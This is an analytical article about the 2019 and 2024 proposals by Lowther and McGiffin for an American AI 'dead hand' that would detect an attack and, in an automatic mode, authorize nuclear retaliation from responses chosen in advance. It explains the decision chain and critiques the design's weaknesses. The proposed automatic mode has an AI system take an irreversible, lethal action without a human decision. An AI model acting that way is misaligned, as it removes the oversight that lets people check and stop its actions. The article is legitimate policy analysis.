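# The 2019 Proposal for an American Automated Nuclear Retaliation System

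## How the United States would decide on nuclear retaliation today

In August 2019, the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time a president would have to answer an attack, and that the United States might therefore need an artificial intelligence system to detect the attack, choose a response the president had approved beforehand, and order it. The article drew attention because in American practice the president personally gives that order, and because its title came from the nickname of a Soviet system for retaliating after the country had lost its leaders.

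### NC3 and its three tasks

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, people and procedures through which a president learns of an attack and orders nuclear forces to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, repeats an estimate that NC3 consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It also cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that sustaining and modernizing them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

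The United States added parts to this system as weapons got faster. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach North America, and the United States and Canada built 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle, finished in 1957, to detect them. By that year the Soviet Union had a missile that could cover the distance in under thirty minutes, and the new radars could not detect it. The Air Force responded with missile-warning radars in 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that shrinking warning time is an old problem.

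The 2019 proposal divides the work of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into three tasks: detecting a launch and establishing what it is, deciding on a response, and directing, which means getting the order to the forces that will carry it out. The Pentagon lists five functions, four of which fit these tasks fairly well. Situation monitoring is part of detecting, planning and decision-making are part of deciding, and force direction is part of directing. The fifth, force management, covers the assignment, training and upkeep of the forces, and continues whether or not there is a crisis.

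Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) use nearly the same division in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. They object to the common picture of a single fast pass from warning to launch, because a president and advisers may go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, and may decide not to use nuclear weapons.

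NC3 also has to meet two competing demands, which Cortino and Murphy describe using the Pentagon's label "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, however badly the system is damaged, and they must never launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without the president's authority. Much of the argument over automation concerns how far engineers could make ordered launches more reliable without making an accidental or unauthorized launch or detonation more likely.

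### Who may give the order

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to a Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only lawful orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

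The legal basis for the president's sole authority over nuclear use is less clear than the practice. Brookings (2020) notes that the Constitution does not directly address nuclear use and gives relevant powers to both Congress and the president. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, sole authority rests largely on policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948, though officials often cite the president's role as commander-in-chief as its legal basis.

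If the president dies or cannot act, the authority passes down the line of succession set by the Presidential Succession Act, so someone can always legally give the order. In practice, finding that person and connecting them to the forces during an attack could be difficult.

A president could also authorize subordinates before a war to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, for instance if they lose contact with Washington. This is called pre-delegation. Chambers and colleagues say only that a president can do this "in theory." They write that the normal expectation is strict positive control, under which the president approves a specific course of action in more operational detail than almost any other military decision requires. Pre-delegation differs from automation because a commander who holds such authority still has to judge whether the stated circumstances exist, and can hesitate.

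### An intercontinental attack, minute by minute

If Russia launched a large number of missiles at the United States from Russian territory, they would arrive in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Official accounts describe the steps that would follow the launch but give little detail about how long each would take, and Chambers and colleagues point out that an unclassified paper cannot describe some of the operational details. The timing of the steps is therefore less certain than the total time available.

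At minute zero, the missiles leave their silos or mobile launchers. American infrared satellites detect the intense heat from their engines while the engines are still burning, "within minutes of liftoff" according to Cortino and Murphy. Human analysts then use the data to estimate the scope of the attack and consider whether the warning makes sense given the international situation.

The engines then burn out and the missiles coast through space. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom begin to track them as they come into view. The radar data allow the warning system to meet a standard called dual phenomenology, which requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles to confirm a reported attack before officials treat it as real. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects the echo of its own radio pulse,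 so something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other at the same time and in the same way. The check takes time because radar can't confirm an attack until the missiles are well into their flight. Planners accept the delay because the American warning system has raised false alarms, notably in 1979 and 1980.

Officers and advisers would next usually hold a conference call among themselves, and could end the process there if they concluded that the warning was false. The president would join a call only for the gravest warnings, along with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other commanders, to hear an assessment of the attack and the options for responding. When Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019, the president would have received this briefing by voice or video link when time was shortest. The Air Force was then leading work on a tool to present the information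 visually.

The president now has to choose a response. A military aide who stays close by carries the emergency satchel, or "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. With only a few minutes to decide, the president would almost certainly choose from the book, though with more time the president could ask Strategic Command, the headquarters in Nebraska responsible for nuclear operations, to draw up a different plan. In that sense, planners have prepared part of any hurried American response in advance, but the president still has to decide which option to use, if any.

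The president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. It attributes the estimate to "some analysts", so this is not an official limit. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a disarmament specialist at Princeton, estimated at most 10 minutes for an attack by 100 Russian missiles arriving within half an hour, The Japan Times (2017) reported. His estimate may not be independent confirmation, because he may well be one of the analysts the Service meant.

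To give the order, the president reads out identifying codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which sends the forces a coded instruction called an emergency action message. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. If an incoming missile takes half an hour to arrive, this leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything from the first satellite signal to the president's decision.

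According to the published figures, the missile's flight lasts 30 minutes, a land-based launch takes two and the president has ten to decide. That leaves about 18 minutes for detecting and assessing the attack, assembling the conference and transmitting the order, unless the estimates include a safety margin. Using computers to process warning data faster could give the president some of those minutes, and it would be a much more modest use of them than a system that gives the order itself, because the president would still make the decision.

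A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast would arrive in about 15 minutes, according to both Lowther and McGiffin and the Congressional Research Service. That is half the flight time of a missile from Russia. Launching takes two minutes, which leaves thirteen for everything else. If the steps before the president's decision really needed eighteen minutes, the president would have no time to decide, so the familiar figure of ten minutes applies only to the longer flight. In practice, officials would have to compress or skip some steps, or give up on launching before the first warheads landed. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack aimed at the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time.

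### Launch under attack or second strike

The half-hour deadline applies only to launch under attack, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming weapons destroy the forces to be fired. A president willing to rely on a second strike, which is retaliation with whatever forces survive, can wait for the explosions, find out what happened and who did it, and respond hours or days later.

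Chambers and colleagues attribute nearly all of the time pressure to the intercontinental missiles, which sit in fixed silos that Russia can target. Bombers can leave their bases if warning comes early enough. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, so it hardly matters that their launch process takes twelve minutes. The United States would still have a large force at sea after losing its silos, so successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack for deterrence.

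The United States nevertheless keeps the option of launching under attack. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the military as always ready to launch promptly on warning if the president authorizes it. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service hold that launch under attack was the leading option in Cold War planning, whatever the declared policy. Opponents want to remove the option so that a president would have to wait for better information and could not start a war over a false alarm. Defenders reply that a president can already wait, and that an enemy has less to gain from striking first if it knows the silos might be empty by the time its warheads arrive.

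Chambers and colleagues advise against giving up prompt launch, but other experts were less committed to it. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a Stanford workshop where fifty specialists discussed how thoroughly rethinking the purpose of NC3 would almost certainly make launch under attack a lower priority, except during a sustained crisis.

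A president deciding in haste may launch on a false or misread warning, or may fail to launch in time when launching would have helped. Lowther and McGiffin write mostly about the second error, and they have in mind a massive surprise attack. Of the extreme circumstances, this is the least likely but most consequential according to Chambers and colleagues, who judged in 2019 that only Russia had enough weapons to contemplate it. They thought an enemy was more likely to use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, in which case a president would have hours or days to decide.

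Waiting also carries a risk, because the submarines may survive an attack even if the president, the successors or the communication links to the fleet do not. A president who expects decapitation, an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who can order retaliation, therefore has a reason to launch early even if every submarine is safe.

### What machines do already

Lowther and McGiffin date automation in NC3 to the 1960s, when both superpowers began to automate threat detection, logistical planning, message traffic and weapon guidance. The American air-defence network SAGE was already linking radars to control centres through one of the first computer networks. People kept control of higher-level assessments and launch decisions because, Lowther and McGiffin write, American leaders were reluctant to automate them given the consequences of a failure.

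| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | Satellites register the heat of the engines | Analysts interpret the data |
| Confirm the attack | Radars track the missiles; a warning network combines the readings | Analysts and officers in conference judge whether the attack is real |
| Choose a response | Communications links and displays present information | The president alone decides |
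| Send the order | Networks carry the coded message | The president gives identifying codes; officers transmit the order |
| Launch | Guidance systems steer the missiles | Crews carry out the order |

This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must make the decision before the system can act. A narrow version of the rule covers only the order to launch. The Biden administration went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, committing to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under that wording, a person must also vouch for the assessment that reaches the president. No version of the rule guarantees that the person has time to question what the computer displays.

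By 2025, modern AI had little visible role in how the United States would decide on nuclear retaliation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But he considered it almost certain that AI would enter the neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems whose output shapes what nuclear decision-makers believe. He also quoted the commander of Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making.

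The Soviet Union took automation further than the United States did. In the 1980s, it introduced Perimeter, the original "Dead Hand", to pass launch orders to nuclear forces if the leadership was lost. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that the system still works and has been improved. Lowther and McGiffin proposed a more ambitious system for the United States, which would also assess the incoming attack and select the response.

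## What Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019

Both authors taught nuclear command to Air Force students. Adam Lowther began his career in the Navy, later worked on nuclear strategy and policy in the federal government, and by 2019 was director of research and education at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute. Curtis McGiffin was a retired Air Force colonel who had spent 17 years in nuclear posts, and was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. They stated in a note that the views were theirs alone and did not represent the Department of Defense. Air University, which runs the Air Force's professional education, reposted the full text on its website with the same note.

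In a follow-up that October, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) recalled that he and McGiffin had been designing courses for the Air Force NC3 Center. The work left them doubting that even a modernized system would give leaders enough time to evaluate an attack, go through the options and direct a response before communications failed.

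### The argument, step by step

In its strongest form, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear deterrence works only while an adversary believes that it cannot destroy the United States by surprise, prevent retaliation, or stop American leaders from commanding their forces.
2. An adversary will believe this only if the United States can detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces in the time the attack allows.
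3. New Russian and Chinese weapons are cutting that time. Hypersonic missiles combine speed with unpredictable flight paths, and stealthy cruise missiles can fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar.
4. The current modernization programme replaces old equipment with newer versions of the same equipment, which does not make up for the lost time.
5. The president can make the decision before an attack begins, and a machine can then carry out the remaining steps faster than people can.
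6. The United States may therefore need a system in which the president approves responses in peacetime, and AI detects the attack, selects the response and orders it.

Lowther and McGiffin do not state the fifth premise in this form, but their argument depends on it. A president can decide how to respond before an attack starts, but nobody can detect the attack or send orders to answer it until it has started. Lowther later described the change as a move from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct".

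The second premise is the most open to challenge. It is true if deterrence depends on launching before the incoming warheads land. If an adversary expects American submarines to retaliate the next day, the United States can respond slowly and still deter it. Lowther and McGiffin would answer that the submarines deter only if someone can still give them an order, so their argument depends on both how well command would survive an attack and how fast the new missiles are.

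As part of their third premise, Lowther and McGiffin write that a president may have "at most, six minutes" to decide. The figure seems to come from Richard Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, whom they quote on the flight time of a hypersonic cruise missile. Defense One's *Concerns mount over spread of hypersonic technology* (2017), which reports on a RAND study of proliferation, gives six minutes as the shortest time in which a missile launched from an aircraft could reach its target. A president would have less than the full flight time to decide, because detection, assessment and transmission of the order also take time. If launching a land-based missile takes two minutes, as Jeffrey Lewis estimates, a president facing a missile six minutes away would have less than four. A president facing missiles launched from Russian territory would still have closer to ten, so six minutes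 is wrong in both cases. Lowther and McGiffin themselves describe hypersonic cruise missiles as still in development.

To support the fourth premise, that modernization would fall short, Lowther cites an unclassified study by David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, and two co-authors. They found that the United States had neglected NC3 and could not guarantee deterrence without modernizing it on a large scale. That finding supports spending more on modernization, but it does not show that modernization would fall short.

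None of the premises deals with launching by mistake. In the Pentagon's "always/never" terms, the argument is only about "always". Lowther wants adversaries never to doubt, "even for a moment", that the United States can command its forces. He and McGiffin acknowledge elsewhere why earlier American leaders kept people in charge of launch decisions, but they do not weigh the danger of a mistaken launch against that of a late one.

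### Three options without AI

Lowther and McGiffin discuss three other ways out before they turn to AI.

The United States could build a sturdier second-strike force, absorb the attack and then decide how to respond. Lowther and McGiffin think this might deter an adversary by making a first strike pointless. They warn, however, that the country would have to accept the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of its leaders, and damage to its arsenal and NC3 system. It would also have to change its spending plans radically, for instance by putting new intercontinental missiles on roads and railways instead of in the existing silos, so that an enemy would have to find them before attacking them.

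Lowther and McGiffin put the cost of the existing modernization plan at $494 billion over ten years. That figure, from the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* (2019), covers operating and maintaining all American nuclear forces as well as modernizing them, and includes $62 billion for likely cost overruns. Command, control, communications and early warning account for $77 billion. The plan gave more money to missile submarines ($107 billion) than to intercontinental missiles ($61 billion), so it already favoured the force most likely to survive a first strike. Lowther and McGiffin do not explain why those submarines would be inadequate for a second strike. The ten-year projection has since risen to $946 billion for 2025 through 2034 (CBO 2025).

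Their next option is pre-emption. The United States would improve its surveillance and intelligence so that it could see an adversary preparing to attack, and the president would have a policy of striking first on that evidence. Specialists call such evidence strategic warning because it comes before any missile is launched. Lowther and McGiffin concede that the policy is "antithetical to American values", but argue that it may be more acceptable than the destruction of American society.

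Another problem with pre-emption, which Lowther and McGiffin don't mention, is that it requires intelligence agencies to foresee an attack reliably enough to justify starting a nuclear war. Earlier in the same article, they complain that American intelligence failed to predict Russia's invasion of Crimea and that the Russians surprise the United States "on a regular basis". If they are right, a president should be very reluctant to launch a nuclear attack based on a forecast of Russian behaviour.

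In the remaining non-AI option, the United States would put its adversaries under the same time pressure. It could place cruise missiles or intermediate-range ballistic missiles near their borders and coasts, and put a new nuclear cruise missile on ships and submarines as well as bombers. The hope is that both sides would find the danger intolerable and negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin say that this kind of pressure led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. They admit that fear of a surprise attack can be destabilizing, and that if even one country, such as China, refused to negotiate, the plan could become a race for first-strike dominance. The precedent had also weakened by 2019. CBO noted that the Trump administration had already announced that it intended to leave the treaty, after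 accusing Russia of violating it.

### The AI option

Lowther and McGiffin describe the AI-based system in only a few sentences. The president would decide in advance how the United States will respond to a given action. AI would then detect an attack, choose the appropriate response from those already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out. They say this would be far more than a "dead man" switch, a device that acts when its operator stops responding, because "the system itself would determine the response based on its own assessment" of the threat.

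This description doesn't specify how much the machine would decide. The president might fill in a table that gives one response for each kind of attack, or might approve a menu of responses and leave the machine to choose among them. Suppose a president has approved two strikes, one against Russian missile silos and a much larger one against every Russian military base, and sensors then indicate that forty missiles are heading for American bomber bases. If the president has filled in a table, the response to such an attack is already set, and the machine only has to work out how many missiles are coming and where they are going. Choosing from a menu would also require the machine to make political judgements about how much damage the United States should do and whether a smaller strike might persuade Russia to stop.

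Lowther and McGiffin's wording can mean either that the president sets the response to each action in advance or that the AI chooses from a set of options. They write that the president decides "what response will take place for a given action", but also that the AI decides "which response is appropriate". They also write of matching planned options to criteria "designed by programmers", so engineers would have to turn the president's intentions into rules precise enough for a computer to apply. Their 2024 version favors the first reading, in which the president sets the responses in advance.

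Lowther and McGiffin give KAIROS, short for Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas, as an example of how such a system might function. The Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had announced this programme seven months earlier in *Generating Actionable Understanding of Real-World Phenomena with AI* (2019). A schema is a stored pattern of how a familiar kind of event usually happens. DARPA's example is a trip to the grocery store, which involves a buyer and a seller, and where the cashier scans the items before the customer pays. The researchers would first develop software that learned such patterns from large volumes of data, then use the patterns to identify important events in multimedia material in many languages, including events whose parts an analyst might never connect.

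KAIROS is a poor model for most of what Lowther and McGiffin want. DARPA's *KAIROS* page describes a "semi-automated" system that would find complex events and bring them to its users' attention. It would have helped people understand what was happening and left them to decide what to do. Lowther and McGiffin's sentence about the programme closely echoes DARPA's announcement, but it has "actionable responses" where DARPA wrote "actionable understanding", which changes the machine's role from informing a decision to making one.

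The programme also relied on large amounts of data about real events, and nobody has data on nuclear missile attacks between countries. Lowther and McGiffin recognize this difficulty. They note that AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing against itself many times, whereas a nuclear conflict offers no such chance to learn by repetition. They infer that a "general" AI that learns may be far harder to design than a "narrow" one that does limited analysis and decision-making. DARPA has since completed KAIROS.

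### How firmly they proposed it

Lowther and McGiffin claim much less for AI than their title suggests. They write that the United States "may need" an automated system and that AI is "no panacea". They say nobody should dismiss respected experts' fear that designers will be unable to control what they build. Their main complaint is that neither supporters of the current modernization plan nor advocates of a much smaller arsenal have accounted for shrinking decision time. They end by saying that which option the country chooses is not their "primary concern".

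They are also inconsistent about how much AI would help. They first write that the AI-based system "could overcome" the compression of time. A paragraph later they write that AI is perhaps best suited to assisting humans, that it may relieve the time pressure "to a small degree", and that a president with six minutes would still face "a fundamental problem". Both claims could be true of different systems. Software that helps a president read the warning data saves some time, while software that acts without waiting for the president saves nearly all the time a person would take to decide. Lowther and McGiffin do not separate the two, so it is unclear which they are recommending. Their 2024 restatement of the proposal, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describes the 2019 idea as a way to "partially address" their concern.

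Most of the press coverage dropped these qualifications. Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summed up the solution as giving AI "control over the launch button". Motherboard, Vice's technology site, also reported it as a plan to give AI control of nuclear weapons, and called it a terrible idea. The headline of Tangermann's Futurism report, *Air Force-Affiliated Researchers Want to Let AI Launch Nukes*, made the proposal sound more definite and more official than it was. Digital Trends' *Experts think America should consider giving A.I. control of the nuclear button* kept some of the caution with the word "consider".

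Tangermann also wrote that the system would not wait for a first strike on the United States, which a reader could easily take to mean that the AI might attack first. Lowther and McGiffin proposed that it respond to weapons already on their way. Field wrote more precisely that the system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear detonation. Pre-emption was the option that involved striking first, and it would have needed no AI. Peter W. Singer, a senior fellow at the New America Foundation, told Motherboard that pre-emption was the suggestion that stood out to him, because it would lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons.

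Lowther complained in October that critics had turned the article into a "straw man". He said that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to draw readers to a neglected subject, and that AI was only one of four alternatives. His complaint is partly justified, but the article gave readers good reason to think that its authors preferred AI. They recommend an automated system in the opening paragraphs, before mentioning any alternative, and return to it after listing the drawbacks of the other three options. Field reported all four options and still concluded that Lowther and McGiffin "clearly appear to favor" the one based on AI.

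Lowther did not retreat very far, however. In the same follow-up he predicted that AI would play a part if presidents had to decide in advance, and that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technologies its leaders now ruled out. He accepted that AI had serious limitations in 2019 but did not expect them all to last. He also objected that sceptics demanded perfection from AI even though people make mistakes under stress too. He argued that the United States had avoided nuclear miscalculations and mistakes by layering its safeguards, and would have to do the same with AI. Together, the two articles present full automation as a serious option that Lowther and McGiffin leaned towards but did not commit to.

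### Launching before impact and retaliating after decapitation

Lowther and McGiffin use "attack-time compression" to describe two different dangers. An attack might destroy American missiles in their silos before the president could order them to launch. It might also kill the president and those next in the line of succession, or cut their links to the forces, so that nobody could order retaliation.

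Lowther and McGiffin alternate between these dangers. They begin with the problem of launching before impact, when a president has too little time to make a considered decision and transmit it. Later they turn to communications after an attack. They distinguish the "thick line", the full range of peacetime links, from the "thin line", the much weaker set meant to survive, and doubt that the old assumptions about its survival still hold. They conclude by asking for an assured ability to "detect, decide, and direct a second strike". A second strike comes after the enemy's warheads have exploded, when speed of detection matters much less.

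The two problems would require very different machines, even though a fast strike on Washington could cause both. That shared cause is a reasonable argument for treating them together, and Lowther connects them in his follow-up, where the deadline is the moment when the thick and thin lines both fail.

| | Launching before impact | Retaliating after leaders are lost |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Sensors report missiles in flight | Nuclear explosions, together with loss of contact with everyone who could give the order |
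| Time to act | Minutes | Hours or longer, if the forces survive |
| What it must judge | Whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading | Whether anyone with authority is still alive and able to communicate |
| What it must withstand | Interference before the warheads land | Blast, electromagnetic pulse and cyberattack |
| Forces that depend on it most | Missiles in silos | Submarines and other survivors |
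| Effect of a false missile warning | The United States may start a nuclear war | None, provided that no explosion follows |

A machine that launches before impact has to quickly interpret indirect evidence, such as the heat of an engine or a radar echo. AI might be useful for this, but a mistake here would also be worst. A machine that retaliates after the leaders are gone needs little intelligence, because sensors can register a nuclear explosion by its physical effects and the system does not have to act quickly. The harder engineering task would be keeping it working through the attack. Its builders would also have to make sure that it did not mistake a broken communications link for the loss of the government.

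The same distinction applies to the weapons that worry Lowther and McGiffin. A faster computer might help against a hypersonic missile that sensors have detected, because it could shorten the time between the first signal and the order. It would do little against a stealthy cruise missile that sensors have missed. If such a missile destroyed the White House without warning, a machine triggered by reports of incoming weapons would not respond, but one triggered by an explosion and a loss of contact still could. Better sensors would help against the undetected missile, and Lowther and McGiffin do want AI to improve detection, but they treat slow processing and missed detection as the same shortage of time.

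The "Dead Hand" of the title was built for the second danger. Field describes the Soviet Perimeter system as acting when it had lost the military leadership and detected signs of a nuclear explosion. Even then, three officers in a bunker had to launch the rockets that would pass on the order. Perimeter was partly meant to make haste unnecessary, since leaders who trust such a system can wait to see whether a warning is real. According to Gizmodo, it was meant to calm hotheads in the Soviet military by assuring them that they could still strike back. Lowther and McGiffin similarly write in their 2024 article that it gave Soviet leaders the chance to ride out a first strike. The system they outlined in 2019 would not allow for that wait, because it would respond to its own assessment of an incoming attack.

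Some remedies for the loss of leaders need no AI. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, took the article to be mainly about decapitation and suggested mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight, and letters of last resort. In Britain, each new prime minister writes these letters to the captains of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Like Lowther and McGiffin's president, the prime minister decides in advance. The captain can then take days to confirm that the government is gone and carry out the instruction, but such a letter would not help launch missiles from silos before the incoming warheads arrived.

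## The 2024 version: presidential choices made in advance

Lowther and McGiffin wrote about the subject again in War on the Rocks on March 28, 2024. By then both worked at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, Lowther as vice president for research and McGiffin as vice president for education. In 2019 they had discussed the AI option in a few sentences and hedged it with "may". In 2024 they concluded that the United States needs such a system, and they described how a president would choose the responses and how the system would apply them.

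### What had changed since 2019

Lowther and McGiffin list what had happened in the five years between the articles. China and North Korea had begun to expand their nuclear arsenals on a large scale. Russia had invaded Ukraine, repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons, and suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which has since expired. They complain that the United States had not added a single weapon or fielded a single new delivery vehicle.

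Little of this directly affects warning time, because having more missiles does not let China deliver them sooner. Lowther and McGiffin now attribute attack-time compression partly to the "sheer number" of capabilities that adversaries are fielding, but they do not explain how numbers shorten the time. The expansion could matter for a different reason. Chambers and colleagues judged in 2019 that only Russia had enough weapons to contemplate a massive attack on the United States, and a much larger arsenal might eventually put China in the same position. Lowther and McGiffin also make an argument unrelated to warning time. They think an automatic response would complicate an adversary's planning and so help offset the relative decline of the American arsenal.

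### How the system would work

The process starts in peacetime, after a president's election. The president reviews a comprehensive set of scenarios for an enemy first strike with advisers and picks a preferred response to each. Staff then enter these choices into the system.

Lowther and McGiffin want this session partly to give presidents practice. They write that the military regularly exercises its nuclear procedures without the president, who would therefore face the real decision without having rehearsed it. They concede that a president might refuse to choose responses in advance, but argue that nobody can know this until someone tries. The session is probably the easiest part of the design to defend, and it needs no AI, so a president could hold it now and keep the results on paper.

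The next step is detection. Lowther and McGiffin give the example of infrared satellites, where algorithms would judge whether a heat signature came from an intercontinental missile faster than the current system does. They point out that this system already collects abundant data for training such algorithms. That partly meets a difficulty they raised in 2019, that a machine cannot practise nuclear war, because satellites have observed many missile tests and the machine can be trained on those to recognize launches. The president's wishes would come from the peacetime session, so the machine would not have to learn them from data.

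Several algorithms of different designs would perform each AI function, and the system would pass on a result only if they all agreed. If they disagreed, a person would have to step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason's work on accidents. Every slice has holes, but an error gets through the stack only where the holes line up, so the protection depends on the algorithms making different mistakes.

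Requiring agreement also slows the system. Suppose it has five AI functions, each performed by three algorithms, and each algorithm independently reads a real attack correctly 99 percent of the time. All fifteen would be right in only 86 percent of real attacks (0.99 to the fifteenth power). In most of the other 14 percent, the system would stop until a person intervened. Lowther and McGiffin do not say who that would be. A watch officer could settle whether a heat signature came from a missile. But if the algorithms disagreed about which response the president would have wanted, only the president could settle it with any authority. The system would then have to wait to consult the president, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

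After identifying an attack, the system compares it with the president's stored choices. In manual mode, the system shows the president the closest pre-selected response during the usual emergency conference, and the president decides. In automatic mode, it authorizes that response itself. Only automatic mode is a dead hand, as Lowther and McGiffin use the term. They imagine a president switching to it during a nuclear crisis and telling the adversary, hoping the warning would encourage restraint.

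### A design borrowed from robot submarines

In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin used DARPA's KAIROS programme as their model. In 2024 they replaced it with the Rational Behavior Model, which researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California developed to organize the software of unmanned vehicles. It suits their purpose much better because its users make the important decisions in advance.

In *The Rational Behavior Model*, Byrnes (1993) divided the software into three levels. The top level holds the mission as a set of rules, which a mission specialist can change without reprogramming the rest. The middle level carries out behaviours such as searching an area, and the bottom level controls the hardware from moment to moment. The arrangement resembles a submarine crew, in which the captain sets the goals, the watch officers manage the tasks and the sailors work the equipment. A robot submarine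 might have orders to search one area, take a water sample there if the search succeeds, and move on to a second area if it fails.

Later versions of the software added a further result. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) describes software in which each phase of a mission can end in success, failure or "constraint". A constraint can mean that continuing would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle cannot tell whether it has succeeded. The software can then turn to steps written for exceptions.

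The comparison with nuclear command is reasonable up to a point. Brutzman and colleagues want people to be able to supervise a vehicle without constant communication, and a president might also be out of contact. But the operator of a robot submarine writes the mission and can trace every branch of it in advance, whereas in a nuclear war the enemy chooses the attack. Four possible attackers, four sizes of attack, five kinds of target, and whether or not a war is already under way would give 160 combinations. A president who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 27 hours, and the list would still leave out attacks on several kinds of target at once.

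Lowther and McGiffin also use the Rational Behavior Model to distinguish their design from general AI, a system with broad, humanlike abilities, which they now explicitly oppose. In their design, AI would interpret sensor data and perform other limited tasks. They insist that a collection of such tools could never become Skynet, the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. This is a fair answer to the fear of a computer with its own aims, but it does not address the more ordinary risk that a narrow program misreads an attack.

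### One crisis in both modes

Suppose that a president has approved three responses to a Russian attack:

| Stored scenario | Response the president chose |
|---|---|
| 10 missiles aimed at one or two military bases | Strike a similar number of Russian bases |
| 200 missiles aimed at missile silos and bomber bases | Strike Russia's remaining nuclear forces |
| 50 missiles aimed at Washington and military command centres | Strike Russia's nuclear forces, its leadership and the rest of its military |

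In a hypothetical case, Russian and NATO troops are fighting in the Baltic states when satellites detect 210 missiles rising from Russia. Radar confirms that they are heading for the American silos in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. The algorithms all give the same result, and the attack fits the middle scenario well.

In manual mode, officers convene the conference and the president sees the strike on Russia's remaining nuclear forces, marked as the choice made in peacetime. The president can order it, pick another option, or wait. Lowther and McGiffin expect the reminder to protect the president from making a bad decision under stress. The president might also find the peacetime choice hard to reject with only a few minutes left.

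In automatic mode, the system finds the same match and authorizes the strike while the president is on the way to a shelter. Most of the time it saves comes from not waiting for the conference or the president's decision. It would still have to wait for the radars, because Lowther and McGiffin keep the rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, and radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. They do not propose replacing the launch crews, who would presumably carry out a valid order with no means of checking the assessment behind it.

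### An attack that fits no scenario

Suppose a Russian submarine in the Atlantic fires twelve missiles. Ten are heading for bomber bases and a naval port. The other two are heading for the Washington area and might hit either the capital or Andrews, the nearby air base that houses the presidential aircraft.

Judged by the number of missiles, this attack is closest to the scenario with ten, and the United States would strike a few Russian bases. If the capital is a target, it also resembles the scenario with fifty, for which the president chose the largest response of all. To pick the closest, the system needs a way of measuring the difference between attacks. Say that programmers count one point for every ten missiles of difference, and *k* points if the attack and the scenario differ on whether the capital is a target. If the system concludes that the two missiles are aimed at the capital,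 the distances are:

- 0.2 + *k* from the ten-missile scenario
- 18.8 + *k* from the 200-missile scenario
- 3.8 from the fifty-missile scenario

The system orders the limited strike if *k* is 3 and the largest one if *k* is 4. If it concludes that the missiles are aimed at Andrews, it orders the limited strike regardless of *k*.

Lowther and McGiffin do not define "closest" or say who would set a number like *k*. Their rule that the algorithms must agree could reveal doubt about what the sensors have detected, but not about what the president would want. Every algorithm could correctly count twelve missiles, predict the same impact points, apply the same *k* and still select a response the president would not have chosen.

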